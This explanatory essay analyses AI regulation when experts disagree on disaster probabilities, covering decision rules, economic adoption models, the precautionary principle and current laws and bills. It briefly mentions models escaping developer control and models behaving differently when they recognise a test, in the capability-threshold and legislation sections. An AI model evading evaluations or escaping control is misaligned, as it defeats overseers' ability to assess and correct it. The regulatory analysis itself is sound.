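The two situations are equally dangerous for the first release. But a safe first release slightly supports the optimistic expert's estimate, so the second release looks a little safer than the first, and each further safe release has the same effect. After ten safe releases, the regulator's trust in the optimistic expert would have risen from 50 to about 70 per cent. Put another way, disasters under the disputed risk would mostly cluster in the world where p is 8 per cent. In that world the first disaster does all the harm, and any later ones would add none.

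Insurers have to pay for every failure, so the same clustering gave them a reason to charge more when experts disagreed. But humanity can go extinct only once, so for the same average risk per release, it is more likely to survive when the dangers cluster.

#### Randall's reply

Randall objects that the comparison works only if the known and unknown risks have the same average, which regulators can rarely be sure of. No one can calculate an average for Ellsberg's unknown urn without further assumptions. The 0.71 chance of avoiding disaster depends on giving the two experts equal weight. If the worried expert deserves more than about 59 per cent of the weight, ten releases at the disputed risk are more dangerous than ten at a known 4.05 per cent. At 75 per cent, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.57.

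The best policy also depends on the source of the ambiguity. When nobody can tell in advance which patients a treatment will help, patients gain from having several to try. But when the uncertainty is about the treatment itself, Randall argues that testing it before release is better than letting patients find out for themselves. Neither case is a reason to approve more dangerous treatments. Applied to AI, this would favour letting schools or hospitals try several systems to see which suits them, while testing models for the ability to design weapons before anyone can use them.

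To separate ambiguity from learning, Randall imagines games in which a player draws ten balls from an urn and wins $10 for each yellow one. Not knowing the mix at the start benefits a player who can swap a bad urn for another. It doesn't benefit a player who must keep the same urn, and that player will dislike it if ambiguity-averse. Randall concludes that ambiguity is never attractive in itself, except perhaps to desperate people. But in these games the winnings add up and no draw ends the game, so the games leave out the reason the disputed risk had the better odds in the ten releases, where nobody switched.

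Randall's point about penalties is a stronger objection to learning by trial. He borrows an example from Eric Naevdal and Michael Oppenheimer, in which someone earns money for each step they take, blindfolded, towards a cliff. If the fall is bad enough, it may be best not to take any steps. Learning by trial is useful when mistakes are tolerable, and less so as the penalty grows. It also works only if the edge stays where it is. For example, a regulator can learn little from ten safe releases about an eleventh model that is far more capable.

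Finally, Randall denies that a regulator must maximise the average outcome. People may reasonably want approved treatments to be safer than the illness by a clear margin, partly because they feel more responsible for harm from something they chose to do. A regulator may likewise care about the chance of survival under each estimate. If the worried expert is right, the chance of getting through ten releases without disaster is about 0.43, compared with 0.66 at the known risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser show that disagreement need not lower the average chance of survival, but an ambiguity-averse regulator can accept their arithmetic and still choose the known risk.

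Early users can bear the danger of a trial whose results benefit others. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe two patients who could each take an existing drug worth 70. A new drug is equally likely to be worth 58 or 80. If one patient tries it first, that patient expects 69, while the second can wait for the result, choose the better drug, and expect 75. The pair's expected total rises, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that medical ethics bars doctors from giving the first patient a worse treatment for the second's benefit. The early release of a dangerous AI model may endanger many people who never agreed to the trial.

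### Models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to AI by modelling an economy that can adopt a productive new technology sector by sector while it learns whether the technology is harmful. The best path is gradual, typically slow at first and then faster. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because a more productive technology would also do more harm. Companies that do not pay for all the damage they cause adopt it too quickly.

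The case for waiting depends on how people learn. In this model, they learn as time passes, whatever the regulator or the companies do. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the technology is harmful and, if it is, a 10 per cent chance each year that people find out. If they have found no harm after ten years, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 26 per cent, so it is safer to adopt the technology then than at the start.

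The economist Joshua Gans changed this assumption. In his model, as Koh and Sanguanmoo explain in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), learning happens only if people adopt the technology. Ten years of waiting would then leave the chance of harm at 50 per cent. This generally favours faster adoption, so that harms come to light sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. Each assumption seems right for some AI harms. Researchers can test before release whether a model helps to design a virus, but they may not discover how AI companions affect teenagers until many teenagers use them.

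Even a regulator who knew how learning works would need to estimate the harm. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the best policy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on whether damages exceed certain thresholds, and ask how anyone would estimate those damages before they occur. This is hardest for outcomes that no one has listed.

#### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, another economist, asked in 2023 how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In a simple version, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, the value of life after T years is 6 + 0.1T, and people choose T to maximise:

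e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

After T years, the value of life is 6 + 0.1T. One more year adds 0.1 to that value but brings an expected loss of 1 per cent of it. People should therefore stop when 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T) equals 0.1, which happens after 40 years. Humanity survives that long in two-thirds of cases, and people are then about 55 times richer. If relative risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, extra wealth adds less to the value of life, and people should stop after less than five years.

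#### A worst-case model of regulation

Koh and Sanguanmoo address ambiguity more directly. In their model, a developer learns privately about a technology's harms and always wants to develop it further than the regulator does. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, or how fast, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result across every way the developer might learn.

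A run without accidents can make the developer just optimistic enough to continue. Suppose a company earns the 50 billion from a safe release but would bear only a tenth of the 950 billion cost of a disaster. Releasing the model benefits the company on average if the chance of disaster is below about 34 per cent, but benefits society only if it is below 5 per cent. Between these limits, the company goes ahead when the regulator would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under an ordinary tax on each unit of development, the worst way of learning keeps the developer's estimate in this range, and the losses to society can grow without limit.

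Their solution is a fixed fee and a hard quota. The fee does not rise with each further step, so a developer who receives bad news has no added reason to ignore it or stop too soon. The quota, which they compare to the boundary of a regulatory sandbox, stops development even if the developer remains optimistic. The regulator can raise or lower the quota as its own beliefs change, but should not adjust it in response to the developer's private optimism.

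This is a worst-case rule like maxmin, but it applies to what the developer may learn. The regulator and the developer start with the same single probability that the technology is harmful, so the model does not cover how a regulator should act when experts disagree about that probability, with estimates of 0.1 per cent and 8 per cent.

#### What the models assume about probabilities

| Model | Probability of harm | Ambiguity | Main result |
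| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | One, which changes as time passes | None | Adopt slowly, then faster |
| Gans | One, which changes only with adoption | None | Often adopt sooner |
| Jones | One fixed chance of extinction per year | None | Stop when the danger outweighs further growth |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | One shared starting probability | About what the developer will learn | Fixed fee and hard quota |

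Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Jones therefore do not directly address ambiguity aversion. Their reasons for delay or speed would apply even to a regulator who does not mind ambiguity. Models of AI regulation in which the regulator dislikes ambiguity about the harm itself are much harder to find than similar models of climate policy.

Suppose that, in Jones's model, one expert puts the yearly chance of extinction at 0.5 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent, so that the average is still 1 per cent. A planner who initially trusts them equally would use AI for about 56 years instead of 40 because, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser explain, each year of survival makes the lower estimate more credible. A maxmin planner would act on 1.5 per cent and stop after about seven years. A government applying Jones's model would have to decide how to treat such disagreement before it could say whether 40 years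 is too long or too short.

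## What ambiguity models imply for the precautionary principle

Many treaties and laws use the precautionary principle to guide how governments handle disputed dangers. The principle is only loosely related to ambiguity aversion, though it can sound like a legal form of it. Some versions of the principle follow from ordinary expected utility, while others demand far more caution than maxmin does.

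### Weak and strong forms

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. This weak form of the principle bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same idea to human extinction from AI, and argues that international law could in theory require precautions because the science is unsettled.

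Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may start a risky activity until someone has shown that it is safe. In 2002 the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder asked the US Senate to apply this rule to genetic modification and wait for evidence "that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that this standard is higher than a criminal court's, since proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves some room for error. The scientists and activists who signed the Wingspread Statement in 1998 took a middle position, putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity but not saying how much proof is enough.

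The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to the weak form. The Commission wanted precautions to be proportionate, to take account of costs and benefits, and to change with new evidence. It let governments require producers to supply the scientific proof, but only case by case and "not as a general rule", according to edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle, though most experts agreed that the principle does not call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

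### Which decision rules fit each form

A regulator who follows subjective expected utility already obeys the weak form, because it acts on its best estimate without waiting for proof. If the average of the two experts' estimates rose from 4.05 to 5 per cent, this regulator would restrict the AI model, however much the experts still disagreed. The weak form rules out treating an unproven danger as no danger. It also conflicts with Bewley's rule when permission is the default, since the model then stays on the market until every expert favours restrictions.

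An ambiguity-averse regulator may not follow even the weak form of the precautionary principle. In the earlier safety filter example, the maxmin regulator used uncertainty as a reason to reject a precaution that was worth its cost on average.

The strong form is stricter than maxmin. If the higher estimate were 4 per cent, a maxmin regulator would permit the model, although nobody had shown it to be safe. A regulator following Blackwelder's version would have to ignore the probabilities and compare only the worst outcomes. The Wingspread version is closer to Bewley's rule with delay as the default, because the company must convince every expert that release is better than delay, but need not prove that the model is harmless.

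Kaivanto traces the strong forms of the precautionary principle to "protected values", things people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone who regards a disaster as infinitely bad would ban a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, even if everyone agreed on that probability. Ambiguity aversion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for either form.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, argues that risk avoidance is a better basis for precaution. A risk-avoidant person gives more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. A risk-avoidant regulator might therefore delay the model even if both experts said 4.05 per cent, whereas a maxmin regulator would permit it. Risk avoidance seems closer to what most supporters of precaution want, since a possible catastrophe does not become more acceptable when experts agree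 on its probability.

Rules that refuse all trade-offs also have a logical problem, which the philosopher Martin Peterson pointed out in 2006. Suppose a rule ranks plans only by their chance of catastrophe, and two plans each have a 2 per cent chance. The catastrophe would probably kill a million people under the first plan and a billion under the second. The rule treats the plans as equal, although the first is plainly better. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that such conflicts remain even if people cannot compare all the probabilities or outcomes.

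Stewart suggests combining trade-offs and precaution in two steps. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best under at least one plausible probability, and then applies maxmin to those. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 to 70 are red. You can take $40 for certain, bet that a ball drawn from the urn is red, or bet that it is not, and a winning bet pays $100. Maxmin alone favours the $40, because each bet may be worth only $30. But one of the bets is always worth at least $50, so Stewart's rule removes the $40. In the licensing example, each of the three options is best at some probability between 0.1 and 8 per cent, so Stewart's rule removes none of them and leads to delay, as maxmin does.

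### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using a worst-case rule only in special circumstances, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. The rule is maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option without using any probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four conditions:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
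- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either win $100 or get shot, and in the second, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea of the odds, the second would be the sensible choice.

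Regulators lack reliable probabilities for some AI dangers, such as misaligned AI, but have better ones for others, such as cybercrime. Even for dangers like misaligned AI, experts may know enough to rule out some probabilities. If a regulator has good reason to believe that the probability lies between 0.1 and 8 per cent, for example, it should use that range, which maximin ignores.

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would clearly be unacceptable. But the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, and delay may not guarantee one if another developer could cause the same disaster.

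Whether such a disaster is realistic is more controversial. Hopster explains that many defenders of precaution require a minimum level of plausibility, so that governments need not respond to every imagined catastrophe. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that extinction from AI is more than a fantasy because its main steps have precedents. AI already outperforms people at some tasks, AI systems have failed to follow their makers' goals, and humans have driven less capable species extinct. Tokson suggests multiplying estimates for these steps to get an overall probability, but also recommends maximin. These proposals are hard to reconcile, because a reliable overall probability would remove one of Gardiner's reasons for using maximin. If the estimate is unreliable, the precedents still support taking the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely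 it is.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Permitting the model is worth 49 billion if the optimistic expert is right, and a government that wants better medicine or less poverty will care about that gain. In Jones's growth model, too, how long people should use a dangerous AI depends heavily on how much they value extra wealth. Gardiner's conditions therefore support some AI precautions better than others. Most users would lose very little if a model were prevented from helping people design viruses, but they would lose all its benefits if it were banned.

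### When Sunstein accepts worst-case rules

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle, but he does not reject maximin altogether. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) defends it against the charge that it assumes infinite risk aversion, because the charge applies only when people know the odds, and sometimes they don't. He also denies that people's choices prove they have usable probabilities for everything. He gives the example of his two Labradors, whose choices about cars and strangers imply probabilities even though the dogs can still face real uncertainty.

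Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, with no known probabilities. Regulators following maximin would ban it, giving up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. A society that followed maximin and paid to remove every catastrophic hazard of unknown probability might also have no money left to address very bad hazards with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

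Sunstein finds maximin most attractive when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and caution does not cost too much. The licensing example meets only part of this test. A possible loss of 950 billion is a strong reason for delay, but the model could also bring 50 billion in benefits. For the hardest cases, he thinks no simple rule works and someone has to use judgement. He still considers strong protection against a possible catastrophe, including one from AI, reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

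### When the precaution is dangerous too

Sunstein also objects that precautions can create uncertain risks. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives the example of nuclear power. Power companies opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident but only 194 in the three decades after it. Avoiding nuclear power looked cautious to people who thought mainly about accidents and waste. Given the dangers of climate change, the OECD asks whether using nuclear power might now be the cautious choice.

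Delaying an AI model could have a similar drawback. Suppose its customers might switch to a less careful rival, whose model would at worst have a 6 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000 billion. The worst expected value of delay is then −60 billion instead of 0. Restricting the model might also drive some customers to the rival. If 40 per cent of them switched, and the danger from the rival's model were proportional to the number who switched, the worst expected loss from restriction would rise by 24 billion.

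| Option | Worst value if delay is safe | If delay helps the rival | If restrictions help the rival too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Restrict | −7 | −7 | −31 |
| Delay | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Maxmin choice | Delay | Restrict | Permit |

The maxmin regulator switches from delaying the model to permitting it, although neither expert has changed their mind about how dangerous it is. A regulator that uses a worst-case rule therefore has to apply it to every option, including delay. But companies have an interest in warning about careless rivals, so the regulator should examine those warnings as critically as warnings about the model.

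Which choice counts as cautious sometimes depends on the decision rule. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. A chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death has a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 with treatment, if the chemical fails, and 7 without it, if the chemical would have worked, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, while others prefer minimax regret because it takes lost benefits into account.

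### How likely a harm must be

Break-even analysis asks how likely a harm has to be before a rule is worth its cost. Restricting the AI model instead of permitting it gives up 25 billion if there is no disaster and saves 575 billion if there is one. The two options are equally good when:

25(1 − p) = 575p

This gives p = 25/600, or about 4.2 per cent. Delay gives up another 25 billion compared with restriction and saves 375 billion in a disaster, so it is better when p is above 25/400, or 6.25 per cent. The experts now only have to say whether the probability is below 4.2 per cent, above 6.25 per cent or in between, rather than agree on a number.

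The two experts in the example still disagree, because one's estimate is above both thresholds and the other's is below both. But break-even analysis shows when their disagreement does not matter. If the restrictions gave up less than about 0.58 billion in benefits and still saved as much in a disaster, even the optimistic expert would support them. The regulator could then act without deciding whom to trust or how averse to ambiguity it should be. Companies and regulators can therefore avoid some disputes about probability by finding cheaper precautions.

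The calculation requires an agreed figure for the damage. If a disaster cost ten times as much under both options, restrictions would be worthwhile when its probability was above about 0.43 per cent, instead of 4.2 per cent. Sunstein adds that break-even analysis cannot settle cases where both the benefits and the harms might be enormous and nobody can put bounds on their probabilities. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend leaning towards caution because some AI harms might be nearly existential, but treating each rule as one that governments can later expand, revise or abandon.

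### Weighing two kinds of error

Since 2013, European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle" alongside the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, lawmakers should fully assess how a rule would affect innovation. Under the strongest versions, companies may go ahead with a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Both require the regulator to consider what would be lost by stopping a harmless product as well as the damage from allowing a harmful one.

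To show this, Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from imperfect tests. Suppose a test gives each AI model a score, and harmful models tend to score higher than harmless ones. The regulator stops any model that scores above a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on the ratio:

R = (chance of being harmless × cost of wrongly stopping it) / (chance of being harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

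Each cost is the loss compared with the right decision. If R is very small, the best cutoff is so low that almost every model fails. Waiting for the result is then pointless, and the regulator should act at once, as the weak precautionary principle recommends. If R is very large, almost every model passes and the regulator should allow the product. Between these extremes, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

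The size of this middle range depends on how good the test is. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width. "Stop" means that over 99.6 per cent of harmless models would fail, and "allow" means that over 99.6 per cent of harmful ones would pass. This threshold is roughly the tolerance in Kaivanto's illustrations.

| How often a harmful model outscores a harmless one | Stop if R is below | Allow if R is above |
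| --- | --- | --- |
| 56% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 76% | 0.043 | 23 |
| 92% | 0.0007 | 1,500 |

In the licensing example, we can call the AI model harmful if the worried expert is right. If we leave out the restricted version, wrongly delaying the model costs 49 billion and wrongly permitting it costs 30 billion. With equal trust in the experts, R is about 1.6, in the middle range for all three tests. Using the 76 per cent test, the regulator should stop about half of harmful models and a sixth of harmless ones. This raises the expected value from 9.5 billion without the test to about 13.1 billion.

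The method can include the risks created by the precaution itself. If delay led to an expected loss of 10 billion because of a rival, wrongly delaying would cost 59 billion and rightly delaying would save only 20 billion. R would rise to about 3, and under the weakest test the regulator should allow the model immediately.

Kaivanto thinks regulatory test environments, often called sandboxes, are useful in the middle range. A company tries its product on a limited scale, usually for about six months, while the regulator watches. This limits the damage from either mistake and helps the regulator tell harmful products from harmless ones. There were 142 active sandboxes worldwide by 2024, and that year the UK medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices.

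Sandboxes suit particular products better than the general-purpose models behind them. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list all the possible harms, and copies can easily cross borders. A small trial also offers little protection if a single user could cause a disaster.

Ambiguity remains in Kaivanto's framework because R depends on how much the regulator trusts each expert. If the regulator gave the worried expert 90 per cent of the weight, R would fall from 1.6 to 0.18, and a regulator using the weakest test should then stop the model at once. Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will dispute both the costs and the probabilities. If these groups do not trust the tests at all, the middle range disappears, and one group will demand an immediate ban while another demands immediate release.

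### Howell's case against precautionary AI rules

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that precautionary rules rely on knowledge that nobody has. Risk management works when engineers can list what may go wrong and test for it. Generative AI produces endlessly varied outputs, and people use it in complex social settings that nobody fully understands. No approval process can prevent a harm that nobody has thought of, so society will have to accept some harm while it learns. Howell recommends rules for particular uses, along with compensation and insurance for people harmed by AI.

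In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Howell gives drug approval as an example of the precautionary approach and argues that general rules of this kind suited older AI systems better than large language models. In Gans's model of two competing technologies, making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance, which gives some theoretical support for relying on compensation. The best policy in the model depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits.

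Howell's argument is convincing for many ordinary harms. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, a court can order compensation, and a financial regulator will probably understand the problem better than a general AI agency would. But compensation works badly for catastrophes. A company that could pay only a small part of the damage might still profit from a release that is too dangerous for society, and human extinction would leave no one to compensate.

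Many of the worst dangers are also already known. Experts disagree about how likely an AI model is to help someone make a biological weapon, but they know what to test for. Rules for particular uses would not cover this danger well, because a terrorist would not apply for permission to use the model.

Unlisted outcomes support precaution only if we assume that delay would do better in them than permission. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives all unlisted outcomes a single combined weight and requires a limit on how much the options could differ in them. In the licensing example, permitting the model is worth 9.5 billion more than delay when the regulator averages the experts' estimates. If listed outcomes have full weight and unlisted ones have a weight of 5 per cent, delay is better only if it would do at least 190 billion better in the unlisted cases.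 An advantage that large is plausible if most surprises from a new model are unpleasant and delay brings few of its own. If delay could bring equally bad surprises, unlisted outcomes give no reason to prefer it.

*Radical Optionality* takes a middle position, in which governments avoid overregulation for now but build the information, staff and legal powers to act later. This would address some of Howell's concerns about strict early rules. It would protect people from a catastrophe only if governments recognised the danger while they could still stop it.

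## How AI rules act when probabilities are missing

Lawmakers have had to write rules for powerful AI without an agreed probability of disaster. They mostly rely on facts that are easier to check, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They also decide who has to prove what, and whether a model stays on the market during a dispute.

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law. The main bill before it is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed it still with House committees in September.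 The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before a new Congress meets in January.

### Exact harms, undefined probabilities

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An expected utility calculation uses both, but the Act does not set a probability at which a model becomes too dangerous. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for companies that make general-purpose models, companies are meant to estimate both, whether as a number, a place on a risk matrix or a description in words. A company could call the chance of disaster "low" whether it believed the optimistic expert's 0.1 per cent or, perhaps, the worried expert's 8 per cent.

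The American texts are much more exact about the harm than about its probability. SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase and figures, and the text on the New York State Senate's website begins its definition the same way. None of the three texts gives a figure for "material". In the licensing example, even the optimist's estimate implies an expected loss of $950 million, which sounds material, but an official could also dismiss a 1 in 1,000 chance as remote.

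The FRONTIER Act also requires the harm to come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A million small frauds would not count, even if they were certain to happen.

### Computing power as a substitute

Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its maker must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The American texts use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶.

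Computing power is a convenient trigger for AI rules because experts who disagree about a model's danger can still agree on how much computing went into it. Officials can also learn the amount before testing is finished. More computing usually produces a more capable model, which can usually do more damage. But the chance of disaster also depends on the model's safeguards and on who uses it, which a computing threshold doesn't measure.

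Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that 20 models cross the computing threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The rule then misses 2 dangerous models and flags 12 harmless ones. If every flagged model must undergo a $20 million safety test, testing the harmless ones costs $240 million. If flagged models are banned instead, and each harmless model is worth $50 billion, the false alarms cost $600 billion. A computing threshold is therefore much better for choosing which models to examine than for choosing which to ban. The EU, California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all use it to choose which models to examine.

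The threshold also goes out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would need only an eighth as many two years from now, well below the American threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if computing becomes so cheap that harmless models routinely cross the threshold. But the official would also have to consider improvements in algorithms, which can make smaller models dangerous, and only Congress could extend the rules to those models. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction and can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. A company can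 also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the EU threshold, whereas crossing an American threshold mostly settles whether the rules apply.

Company size is an even weaker guide to danger. The FRONTIER Act requires continuous outside assessment only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This protects smaller companies from heavy costs, but a smaller company could release a model as dangerous as a large developer's, possibly with fewer safety staff.

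### Capability thresholds and company commitments

Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to gauge its danger than counting the calculations used to train it. Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. People can accept such a promise without agreeing on how likely an attack is.

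Test results can also be ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company could no longer rule this out. That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that it was. Each company acted on the worst plausible interpretation of its tests, much as a maxmin regulator would. But the safeguards cost far less than withholding the models, so a company that averaged over the possibilities might well have done the same.

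A capability threshold can fail because testers miss an ability or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It can also catch a model that could do something terrible but that nobody is likely to misuse. For some dangers there may be no good test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". A law built on such tests needs to specify what happens when the result is inconclusive, because otherwise fewer models will cross the threshold as the tests get worse.

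Companies also choose most of these thresholds themselves. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to publish their thresholds and how they apply them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should also include a safety margin for uncertainty, but they propose its size. Companies can change their voluntary promises at any time. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar protection. In February 2026, according to *Time*, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

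### Who has to prove what

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to writing expected utility into law. It would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed assessor to check whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

In the licensing example, an assessor who uses the average estimate of 4.05 per cent would count about 48 billion in expected benefits against 38 billion in expected damage and pass the model. An assessor who believes the worried expert would count 46 billion against 76 billion and fail it. The company would prefer to hire the first assessor. The bill discourages leniency by allowing the government to revoke assessors' licences if models they approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. It has no similar penalty for being too strict, though a strict assessor may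 lose customers.

The test also compares releasing the model only with not releasing it. If the chance of disaster is between about 4.2 and 5 per cent, the unrestricted model passes even though a restricted release would be worth more.

An assessor could not stop a release, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a preliminary judgement would be enough for an order of up to 45 days. An order for 90 days would require a full written finding, and each renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

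#### The draft Anthropic bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only after persuading a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds for damage and injuries are the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

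The two bills therefore differ most in whether the model is available during the dispute. It would be off the market under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft it would presumably stay available until the court ruled. The difference matters most when a company plans to publish a model for anyone to download, because a ruling after publication would come too late.

The burden of proof can also decide an evenly balanced case. Suppose a court applied the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", to whether the worried expert is right. This is a better question than whether a disaster is more likely than not, on which the government would always lose because even the worried expert puts the chance at only 8 per cent. If the court trusted the two experts equally, it would give each a 50 per cent chance of being right. The government would narrowly fail to prove its case, and the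 model would stay on the market. If the company instead had to prove to the same standard that the optimist was right, it would fail too, and the model would stay off the market. Neither ruling would depend on the average estimate or the size of the disaster.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft also bars any other agency from suspending a model and does not require its evaluators to have a licence. Stanciuc quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's concern that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony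 Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, explaining that the draft left out some things the company wanted.

#### Permission as the default

California's SB 53 gives state officials no power to block a model. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them if they don't. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

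In the EU, a company can release a general-purpose model without asking permission, but the Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, will have to show that each system meets the AI Act's requirements before selling it, although in most cases they do the assessment themselves.

Some US senators want stronger federal powers over AI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require government testing of the most powerful models before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a separate draft that combines a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies.

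### A fixed waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the danger from AI depends on how companies build and test their models. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is true, but a regulator still needs to know how much each precaution would reduce the danger, and experts disagree about that too.

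The essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the law with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

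A waiting period applies to every such model, so nobody has to estimate the probability of disaster or prove anything first. Its value depends on what testers can learn while it lasts. If they have a 1 per cent chance each day of finding a hidden flaw, their chance of finding it is 13 per cent in 14 days, 45 per cent in 60 days and 60 per cent in 90 days.

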